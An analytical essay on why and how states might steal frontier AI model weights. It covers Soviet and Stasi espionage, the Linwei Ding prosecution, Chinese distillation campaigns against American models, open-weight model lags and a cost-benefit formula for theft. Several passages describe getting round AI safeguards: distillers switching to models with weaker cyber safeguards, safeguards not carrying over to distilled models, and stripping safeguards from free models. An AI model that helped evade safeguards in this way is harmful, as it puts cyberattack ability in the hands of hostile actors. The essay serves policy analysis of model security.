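The Soviet theft of American atomic secrets is the best-known case of espionage for a military purpose. Spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, gave the Soviets about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a chain reaction. Soviet scientists copied this design for their first atomic test, in August 1949.

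The stolen design was especially useful because the United States and its allies had deliberately created a shortage by buying up much of the world's best uranium ore. The Soviet Union could make plutonium from its poorer ore, but extracting the uranium for a simpler bomb would have been slow and expensive.

Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway estimated that they saved two to three years, and that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin doubts that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously. He accepts, however, that the spies removed a lot of uncertainty. Even a short gain can matter. In 1950 Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons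 would deter the Americans from intervening.

East Germany's gains are easier to measure. Glitz and Meyersson tested whether East German industries gained on their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, after receiving more stolen information. They controlled for each side's patents and for how far behind the industry had started. In the published version of the study (2020), they estimated that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. If East German productivity was 40% of the West German level, for example, it would have been about 35% without espionage.

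The Stasi might have sent its spies after industries that were about to improve anyway, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. To check this, the 2017 version also measured the effect using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, and then the sudden loss of particular informants. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. The same version found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the Stasi's scientific espionage a failure because good science needs openness and the Stasi kept what it stole secret.

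Most of East Germany's gains from Stasi espionage came from a few high-quality items, and the gains were largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. Soviet physicists were able to use stolen atomic secrets because they were already very good. This suggests that a country with strong AI developers, such as China, would gain more from stolen training methods than a country with none. Using stolen model weights depends less on the thief's skill. The Stasi rarely stole anything like weights, since most of what it took was information that a factory still had to put to use.

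### The Linwei Ding case

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. The government says Ding copied 1,255 internal documents, about 14,000 pages, between spring 2022 and spring 2023 (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*).

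According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets concerned the hardware and software for training and running large models. They covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department does not list any model weights. Ding was founding a company in China at the time and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, so these documents suited his plan. He also worked on data centres, and may have just taken what he had access to.

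In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They pointed out that in late 2023 he had applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government scheme for attracting skilled people, and had promised to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". They also presented evidence that he meant to work with two state-controlled organisations.

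Judge Vince Chhabria thought this evidence came too late, because Ding had finished copying the files in April 2023 and his dealings with state bodies dated from September and October. In August 2026, Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for trade secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360 reported in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

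On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to Hess (2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

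Even the original verdict would not have shown that Beijing ordered the theft. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria had already ruled that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated it. The case is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese intelligence wants, but better evidence that an engineer can expect stolen AI knowledge to attract investors and perhaps government support. A state that offers such rewards may receive stolen technology without asking anyone to steal it, in which case its interest would not appear on any list of targets.

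### Copying a weapon and copying a model

A state can steal a secret and still be unable to use it. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this problem has grown as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, a rising power could still copy the leading power's weapons, and Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. But Gilli and Gilli found China struggling to make fighter jets as good as American ones, despite its efforts to copy and steal foreign technology. This challenges the assumption, held by many scholars, that a rising power can save time and money by copying what the leading power invented.

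They explain the difficulty in an article for War on the Rocks. A modern weapon can have a huge number of small, subtle faults, any one of which may be enough to ruin a mission. A fighter jet's software runs to millions of lines, and at a rate of 5.9 defects per thousand lines, each million would contain 5,900 defects. Engineers learn to anticipate and fix such faults through long experience. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people can use but have not written down, so a spy cannot get it by copying documents.

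A witness before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014 gave stolen technology more credit. He or she said the most important reasons for China's improved weapons were better manufacturing and access to foreign technology, some of it through espionage (*Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*). This is partly compatible with Gilli and Gilli's view, since a stolen design is more useful to a country that has learned to manufacture well. The witness was also explaining why Chinese weapons had improved, while Gilli and Gilli were asking whether China had caught up.

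Their argument is much weaker for someone who only wants to run a stolen model. Someone who steals the blueprint of a jet engine still has to make special alloys and machine the parts, but a complete copy of a model's weights is the model itself. The developer's engineers may have needed years of experience to train it, but the thief gets the result in the file. The thief still needs suitable chips and software, and it takes skill to run a very large model quickly for many users. Some of the secrets that Ding took concerned this problem. An intelligence service with a few thousand analysts would find this easier than a company with millions of customers.

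Tacit knowledge matters more when the thief wants to build the next model, because the weights do not show how the developer chose the training data, which experiments failed, or how its engineers kept thousands of chips working together for months. It also matters when an armed force connects a model to its own sensors, databases and staff procedures. A state that stole a working model could therefore need a long time to get much military benefit from it, although its translators and hackers could start using it almost at once.

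### What leaders in Beijing believe

Leaders order the theft of technologies they believe are important, and they can misjudge which ones are. Holloway thinks that atomic espionage would have helped the Soviet Union even more if its leaders had paid more attention to the reports they received during the war. According to Gordin, Stalin did not consider nuclear weapons very important in themselves, but he understood how much they mattered to the Americans. A Chinese leader who doubted the value of frontier models might still want one because the US government treats them as vital.

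The technology commentator Parekh (2026) offers some support for Lohn's view that China cares more about putting AI to wide use than about having the most powerful model. In *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, he compares essays on AI's dangers by leaders of American AI companies with what comes out of China, and concludes that China takes note of the warnings and "pragmatically ships" its products. If this describes the government's priorities, frontier weights could rank below chips, robots and factory equipment on its list of targets.

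But Chinese officials have also discussed far more powerful AI. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI helps to improve itself and its abilities grow rapidly. According to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the essay warned that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

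The essay is limited evidence of what China's leaders believe. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also understand the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". But other official statements are consistent with the essay. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the government's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about.

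Chinese companies are openly interested in AI that improves itself. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the general approach "a very plain idea". One blogger's impression is that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect AI to match human abilities, but not to become a superintelligence that far exceeds them. The companies' views could affect the choice of targets if they can send requests to the intelligence services, as East German companies did, but it is unclear whether they can. They can also learn from American models without spies, including through distillation.

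A government can promote practical uses of AI and still want to know what its rival's best model can do. The official warnings make it unlikely that Beijing dismisses frontier models as mere chatbots, but they don't show that it has ordered anyone to steal one. Fear of uncontrolled AI could also lead a government to cooperate. On 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi, President Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. That might slightly reduce the demand for stolen models, but governments often spy on each other while they negotiate.

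### Other states and other reasons to break in

Russia's recent targets fit step 1 better than China's do. For example, the group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage stole software for a drone's vision system. In February 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian whose company trades as Operation Zero, over trade secrets stolen from an American company (King & Spalding, 2026, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*). The US Treasury said the people and companies it sanctioned had acquired and distributed cyber tools harmful to national security. Peter Williams, a former executive of the American defence contractor L3Harris, had pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets (Arab News, 2026, *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities*).

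Tools for breaking into computers have an obvious intelligence use, so this case supports the sceptic's account of what states want. But frontier models can now break into well-defended test networks, so a customer for stolen cyber tools could want a model's weights for the same reason. A state might also be able to buy stolen software from a broker like this one, without using its own spies.

Iran has shown interest in the same kind of use. According to *America's Endangered AI*, OpenAI reported in 2025 that Iranian hackers had tried to use language models for phishing, malware and influence operations. But rented access and free models might meet most of Iran's needs. The United States has less reason than any of these countries to steal weights while its companies lead.

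A service might also break into an AI company to damage its model. *America's Endangered AI* lists several aims attackers could have besides strengthening their own industries. They might want to corrupt a model to degrade the victim's capabilities, disrupt services that depend on AI, or reduce users' trust in the technology, especially among national leaders who have to decide whether to rely on it in a crisis. An attacker can have these motives without having any use for the model. The motives become stronger as a rival's armed forces depend more on such models, as American forces now do for organising intelligence and ranking targets.

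Sabotaging a model doesn't require copying it, but an intelligence service that expected to face an army using a particular model might want a copy to look for situations in which the model makes mistakes. An unreliable model would be a more attractive target for this purpose than a reliable one, as long as the army kept using it.

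## Why steal weights when a service can rent, copy or download a model?

A sceptic can accept that frontier models are valuable to spies and soldiers and still doubt that states will steal them. A state can rent access to a model, download a slightly older one, or use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities into a model of its own. If these substitutes provide most of the value, an intelligence service has better uses for its best people than attacking an AI company. This argument supports step 3, that the weights rank low as targets, and it doesn't depend on step 2.

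In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, warns that adversaries do not need to break into the Pentagon's systems because they can distil the public models those systems depend on. Elbaum wants the United States to protect its lead, but the same reasoning suggests that a rival could do without stealing the weights.

### Renting access

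Renting takes the least effort. The customer pays for each use, needs no chips or engineers, and gets the best model the developer sells. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but resellers provide access there against its rules. The espionage group linked to Russia and the Chinese researcher who built targeting software both used Claude running on computers Anthropic controlled.

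A government can easily afford to rent a frontier model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A paying customer can also switch to each new model as soon as it goes on sale, whereas a thief has only the version it stole.

### Downloading a model

An open-weight model is free to obtain. A state can run it on a closed network, where the developer cannot watch, change or withdraw it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did something similar when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on its own cloud servers. The servers used some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. A state without such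 chips would find it hard to run a large model, whether downloaded or stolen.

How good a substitute this is depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, found that they trailed by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured the lag with an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. For example, if the best open-weight model on 1 May matched the best closed model of 1 January, the lag on 1 May was four months.

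This figure depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these comparisons. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. A rougher calculation gives a similar answer. The open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the gap about seven months.

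The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Its index also leaves out unreleased models. An online post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Government testers have made their own estimates, and there is a newer one for cyber abilities. The table sets them side by side.

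| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| General, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| General, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Cyber, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |

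AISI's estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But AISI warned that they might not match the sudden improvement closed models made in April 2026. Barry's October estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is based on a separate index and does not show the gap narrowing further.

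These averages hide large differences between tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a test of graduate-level science, close to Claude Mythos Preview's 93%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. On a test of attacking known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, they scored 21% and 57%.

Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. At its launch in July, it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for general text and beat the best American models on one kind of coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was significantly worse than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi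 K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

GLM-5.3 followed in August and was much stronger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. Epoch AI reports that it has since produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. A service that needs to get into an ordinary, poorly maintained network could do a lot with a free model like this.

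Banerjee argued that stolen weights would add little if open models trailed by only a couple of months, but the measured lag is two to four times as long. A six-month-old model is still very good at translating documents or summarising foreign newspapers, so theft would probably add little for those tasks. The case against stealing weights is weaker for hacking well-defended targets, where six months can be the difference between failure and success. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the leading models in July, but only its successors could break into AISI's simulated network Zero Energy.

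### Distillation and the American accusations

Through distillation, a state can get a private model better than its developers could have built unaided. It doesn't have to do the distilling itself, because it benefits whenever its companies improve their models this way.

The most detailed official account is a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, which the NSA, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and FBI (2026) published on 8 September. The agencies said that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work and said it had made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

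They also wrote that the companies had done this likely "with Chinese government awareness". A government can know that its companies are breaking a foreign supplier's terms of use, and not interfere, without having directed them to do it. The advisory therefore gives no evidence that Chinese intelligence had asked for American models in any form.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Its foreign ministry told the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry instead defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused the United States of a double standard and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen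 and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates their releases to August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for a later model, in which case only the dates are wrong.

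Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to people affiliated with Alibaba, who made more than 151 million exchanges (each one a request and the model's reply) with Claude between May and July 2026. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models. The table gives Anthropic's figures for five companies and daily averages calculated from them.

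| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

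Some of these exchanges produced no new training material. Z.ai used many of its requests to tidy up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Anthropic shares information with the American authorities, so its figures and the advisory may depend partly on the same evidence.

### How good a copy is

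The number of exchanges indicates how much the companies wanted Claude's abilities, but it doesn't measure how much they gained. Elbaum thinks distillation very likely explains a significant part of China's progress, because Chinese developers lack the computing power for the trial and error it would otherwise require. By Elbaum's figures, the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 15%. But Elbaum accepts that the effect of distillation would be hard to measure precisely. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's results: the company is very good at its work and has been developing this line of models for longer than almost anyone else in the industry.

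A student model learns best what its teacher's answers demonstrate, so a copy can be stronger in some areas than in others. The agencies say that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against cyber misuse, so its answers would have revealed little of its ability in that field. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because Fable 5 came out in June, only weeks before Kimi K3, which left little time for its answers to shape the new model.

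Z.ai's experience is clearer evidence. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's cyber skills before it released GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results poor. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 was very good at cyber tasks. One company's safeguards therefore give limited protection if a competitor sells similar abilities with fewer restrictions.

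Anthropic has also found that a distilled model can acquire dangerous cyber or biological abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It thinks the distilled model learns general reasoning skills that help across subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. This makes distillation more useful to a state than the content of the copied exchanges would suggest, though the distilled model can still be well behind the original.

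### What the substitutes leave out

The main problem with rented access is that the developer can see what the customer is doing. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to weapons work and espionage, shared information about them with governments and other companies, and published descriptions of the cases. Its report on misuse describes a researcher with apparent links to the PLA who was ranking targets in Taiwan. An intelligence service would very much want to keep its own plans out of such a report.

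A customer's questions can reveal its interests to the model's provider even when the answers are public. Anthropic describes a user in China who claimed to edit a defence intelligence publication and lead a team of three. The user had Claude collect public information on foreign microwave weapons and draft briefings for senior Chinese leaders. Anthropic could see which device the team wanted to identify and that the team hoped to develop countermeasures. Anthropic could not confirm whom the user worked for, but a foreign intelligence service would value a record of such questions.

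Some users exposed themselves to Anthropic without knowing that they were using Claude. One, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the PLA, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi. They uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities, and Moonshot forwarded it to Claude. DeepSeek did the same with requests from an IT worker handling data from a Russian defence agency. Those requests contained working login details for a government database. Both users could have avoided this by running an open-weight model on their own computers, so these cases are a strong argument for having weights to run privately, but not necessarily for stealing them.

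Developers can also refuse requests or close accounts. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests from the group in Yemen that was developing a guided rocket. A banned user keeps the work Claude has already done, and this group had also built simulation tools that run without Claude. But a state that came to depend on a rented model could lose it in the middle of an operation.

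The developer might also tamper with a rented model's answers. In their advisory, the three American agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. They do not propose this for spies or weapons engineers. But a foreign service that rents an American model through a false account can't be sure that the answers are unaltered, and it might not notice a small error in a long piece of code.

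A service also can't train a rented model on its secret data without giving that data to the developer. Elbaum argues that when rivals have models of similar quality, the advantage goes to whoever has the best and freshest data for adapting them. A service can adapt a downloaded model with its own data, so stolen weights would only give it a better starting model. The Chinese researcher who built targeting software with Claude also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic does not say why, but an obvious reason would be to keep sensitive data away from Claude.

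Nobody can rent, download or distil a model that its developer keeps to itself. Anthropic has found distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies against the models it sells, but it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the public. Developers often restrict models because of their cyber abilities, so restricted models are likely to be the ones an intelligence service wants most. In an extreme case, Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography.

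Elbaum wants such restrictions to be more common. A recent executive order creates a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to some frontier models up to 30 days before public release. Elbaum proposes extending this into a longer period of exclusive military use and compensating developers for lost sales. This could work well against distillation, but during that period a foreign state could get the model only by stealing it.

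Access to open-weight models also depends on whether developers release them. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Some analysts think the Chinese government may soon restrict open releases of powerful models (Shen 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Those restrictions would matter more to countries such as Russia and Iran than to China's intelligence services, which could presumably still get models from Chinese companies.

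### Where theft would add most

The table compares theft with the substitutes from the point of view of an intelligence service.

| | Renting | Downloading | Distillation | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Best models on sale, minus what they refuse to do | About 4 to 8 months behind the frontier | Uneven copy of a model on sale | The full model, even if unreleased |
| **Secrecy** | Developer and reseller can see the work | Work stays on the service's computers | Copying is visible, later use is not | Work stays on the service's computers |
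| **Control** | Developer can change the model or end access | Full, including retraining | Full, including retraining | Full, including retraining |
| **Cost** | Fee for each use | Chips and staff to run the model | Many requests, plus training and running a model | A difficult operation, plus chips and staff |
| **Risk** | Exposure, bans or altered answers | Hidden flaws, and no guarantee of future releases | Bans, altered answers and diplomatic protests | Failure, discovery and retaliation |

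Stealing weights helps a service most with tasks that need both frontier ability and secrecy, such as hacking a well-defended ministry or looking for weaknesses in an adversary's encryption. A rented model might be good enough for either task, but the developer could watch the work or stop it. A downloaded model would keep the work secret but might not be good enough. A government could get both ability and secrecy by building its own frontier model, but that costs far more than most countries can afford.

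Most other military users would gain much less from theft. A drone maker needs a small model that runs on board, and a staff officer who drafts routine reports can use a free model. Small states and armed groups would struggle to run a frontier model even if they had the weights, and renting spares them the expense of running one.

China and Russia would gain in different ways. China has strong AI developers and a lot of computing power, so it could use stolen weights quickly. But its own models already give it much of what it needs, so it would gain mainly from the most recent advances and from unreleased models. Chinese companies could also use stolen weights for distillation, which means training their own models on the stolen model's answers. They could generate as many answers as they liked without risking a ban, and could record the model's full reasoning, of which Claude's users now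 see only a summary.

Russia would gain more from a stolen model relative to what it can build itself, and it might not want to depend on Chinese companies for its most sensitive work. But it can download the same Chinese models as everyone else, and if it stole a model, it would need enough advanced chips to run it for its hackers and analysts.

The sceptic's second argument will weaken if American developers manage to stop distillation and close resellers' accounts, and if China publishes fewer of its best models. A state that now gets most of what it wants by renting, copying or downloading models would then have more reason to steal the weights.

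## What would stolen weights be worth, and for how long?

A stolen model's value depends on what the thief wants it for and how soon an equally good model is available without theft. In a post, Banerjee considers five motives a government might have for stealing a model: selling access to it, learning how the developer made it, removing its safeguards, reselling the weights, and using it before its release. Banerjee calls the post hastily written, but the list is a useful starting point.

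### Why a state might want the weights

Banerjee doubts that a thief could compete with the developer by selling public access, except perhaps when the stolen model is not yet on sale and offers better performance for its price than any model that is. Even then, the developer could release its best model and undercut the thief. Public sales would also make the theft easy to prove. A developer can train a model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a suspicious service and check for that reaction.

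The weights reveal little about the developer's methods. But Banerjee notes that if a developer trained a model on internal company documents, a thief could extract research secrets by questioning it. A reader of Banerjee's post doubted that current models' training data describes the methods used to train them. That could change as developers hand more of their research to AI agents, because they would have good reason to train the agents on the company's past work. Banerjee also thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's methods too.

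A state can already remove the safeguards from a free model, so removing them from a stolen one helps only with jobs that a free model can't do well enough, such as breaking into well-defended networks.

Banerjee guesses that other countries might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, though perhaps not if free models were nearly as good. The likely buyers are countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Such a buyer would be the seller's rival, and could copy and resell the weights. A broker or criminal group might accept those drawbacks for $100 million, but a major power would have little reason to.

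Banerjee sees more value in using a model before its release if the model speeds up AI research. In Banerjee's example, OpenAI has a future GPT-8 that makes research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by as much and might overtake the United States. Banerjee is less sure that an unreleased model would be worth stealing if it didn't speed up research, but may be underrating models with other rare abilities, such as the ones that found weaknesses in encryption.

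A state might also steal a model to find out how far ahead a rival is, a motive Banerjee does not list. Renting the model doesn't settle this, because a customer can't tell whether the developer has something better or has weakened the version on sale. A government that fears falling behind might value a reliable answer highly, even if it never used the model for anything else.

### The hardware a thief would need

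Running one copy of a large model takes fairly little equipment. Leading developers don't usually publish the size of their closed models, but suppose a model has a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each. The weights then fill 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the weights and some of the text the model is working on. With the older H100, which has 80 gigabytes, the thief would need two eight-chip servers. A model five times as large would need about five H200 servers.

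Training a model takes far more computing. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a RAND researcher, cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, or thousands of graphics chips running for a year.

The number of servers a thief needs then depends on the number of users. Suppose each server produces 1,000 tokens a second, or about 86 million a day, and each user needs a million tokens a day, which is plausible for someone who runs AI agents. An intelligence agency with 5,000 users would need about 58 servers, containing 464 chips. A country that wanted to give the same service to 50 million workers would need about 580,000 servers and 4.6 million chips. The assumptions about speed and use could easily be several times too high or too low, but the country would still need 10,000 times as much hardware as the agency.

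A chip shortage would therefore do much more to stop a country from running its economy on a stolen model than to stop its spies from using one. Russia, for example, might find a few hundred advanced chips for its intelligence services even if it could never supply millions to its companies.

### A simple estimate of the gain

A state's expected gain from an attempted theft can be written as:

**Expected gain = p × g × L − c − d × h**

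Here p is the chance that the theft succeeds, g is the monthly gain from using the stolen model instead of the best alternative, and L is the number of months until the alternatives catch up. The cost of the operation is c, the chance of discovery is d, and the harm from discovery, for example through sanctions, is h.

The table applies the formula to a chatbot that is already on sale and to an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. All the inputs are illustrative guesses, not estimates from any source.

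| Input | Released chatbot | Unreleased research model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 30% | 20% |
| Monthly gain (g) | $10 million | $400 million |
| Months until alternatives catch up (L) | 6 | 9 |
| Cost of the operation (c) | $20 million | $100 million |
| Chance of discovery (d) | 50% | 50% |
| Harm from discovery (h) | $100 million | $500 million |
| **Expected gain** | **−$52 million** | **+$370 million** |

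The expected benefit of stealing the chatbot is 0.3 × $10 million a month × 6 months, or $18 million. Six months is how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. The benefit is less than the $20 million cost of the operation, and the risk of discovery adds another $50 million. The cost excludes hardware because the service would need similar servers to run a free model.

For the research model, the table's figures are based on the assumptions that the country's AI developers spend $2 billion a month on research and that the stolen model makes them 20% more productive than their own models do. This is worth $400 million a month, and the expected benefit over nine months, after accounting for the chance of success, is $720 million. The lag is longer because free models would have to match something that nobody can buy yet. The chance of success is lower because the developer can keep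 an unreleased model on fewer machines.

Different assumptions could reverse either result. Stealing the chatbot would break even at a monthly gain of about $39 million, and a service trying to break into a rival's defence ministry might value the model that highly. Stealing the research model would lose money if the model made researchers less than about 10% more productive, or if the theft had less than about a 10% chance of success. The formula also assumes that the monthly gain stays constant until the alternatives catch up. If the gain instead shrinks steadily to zero over that period, the expected benefit halves, and the research model's expected net gain falls from $370 million to $10 million.

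The harm from discovery is especially hard to put into money. Banerjee thinks a state would damage its diplomatic relations if the world knew it had stolen an American frontier model. But states have accepted such damage before. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that, according to the consensus, China stopped stealing companies' trade secrets after the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi but resumed within months. If so, Chinese leaders probably either expected little punishment or thought the secrets were worth it.

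The chance of discovery depends on how the state uses the model. If it sells access, the developer can test the service with a secret phrase. If it runs the model on a closed network, the developer cannot do this and can discover the theft only from traces of the intrusion or from an informant. Secret use by an intelligence service is therefore safer than any commercial use.

Some benefits also last longer than the six months it will take for a free model to be as good as the stolen one. A service that used a stolen model for one month to find a weakness in a rival's encryption could exploit the weakness until the rival replaced its system, which might take years.

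### A model that speeds up AI research

A model that speeds up AI research can also provide a lasting benefit, because the thief can use it to build a better model of its own. The size of this benefit depends on how much current models help researchers.

Evidence from inside the leading companies suggests that coding agents help a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures their effect on the company's own work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they improved from 13% to 35%. Their success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may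 have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, the agents raise output per person by about two-thirds. A thief would gain less than this, because it would still have its own models without the theft. The question was also hypothetical, and people may be more willing to give up colleagues in a survey than in reality.

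The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

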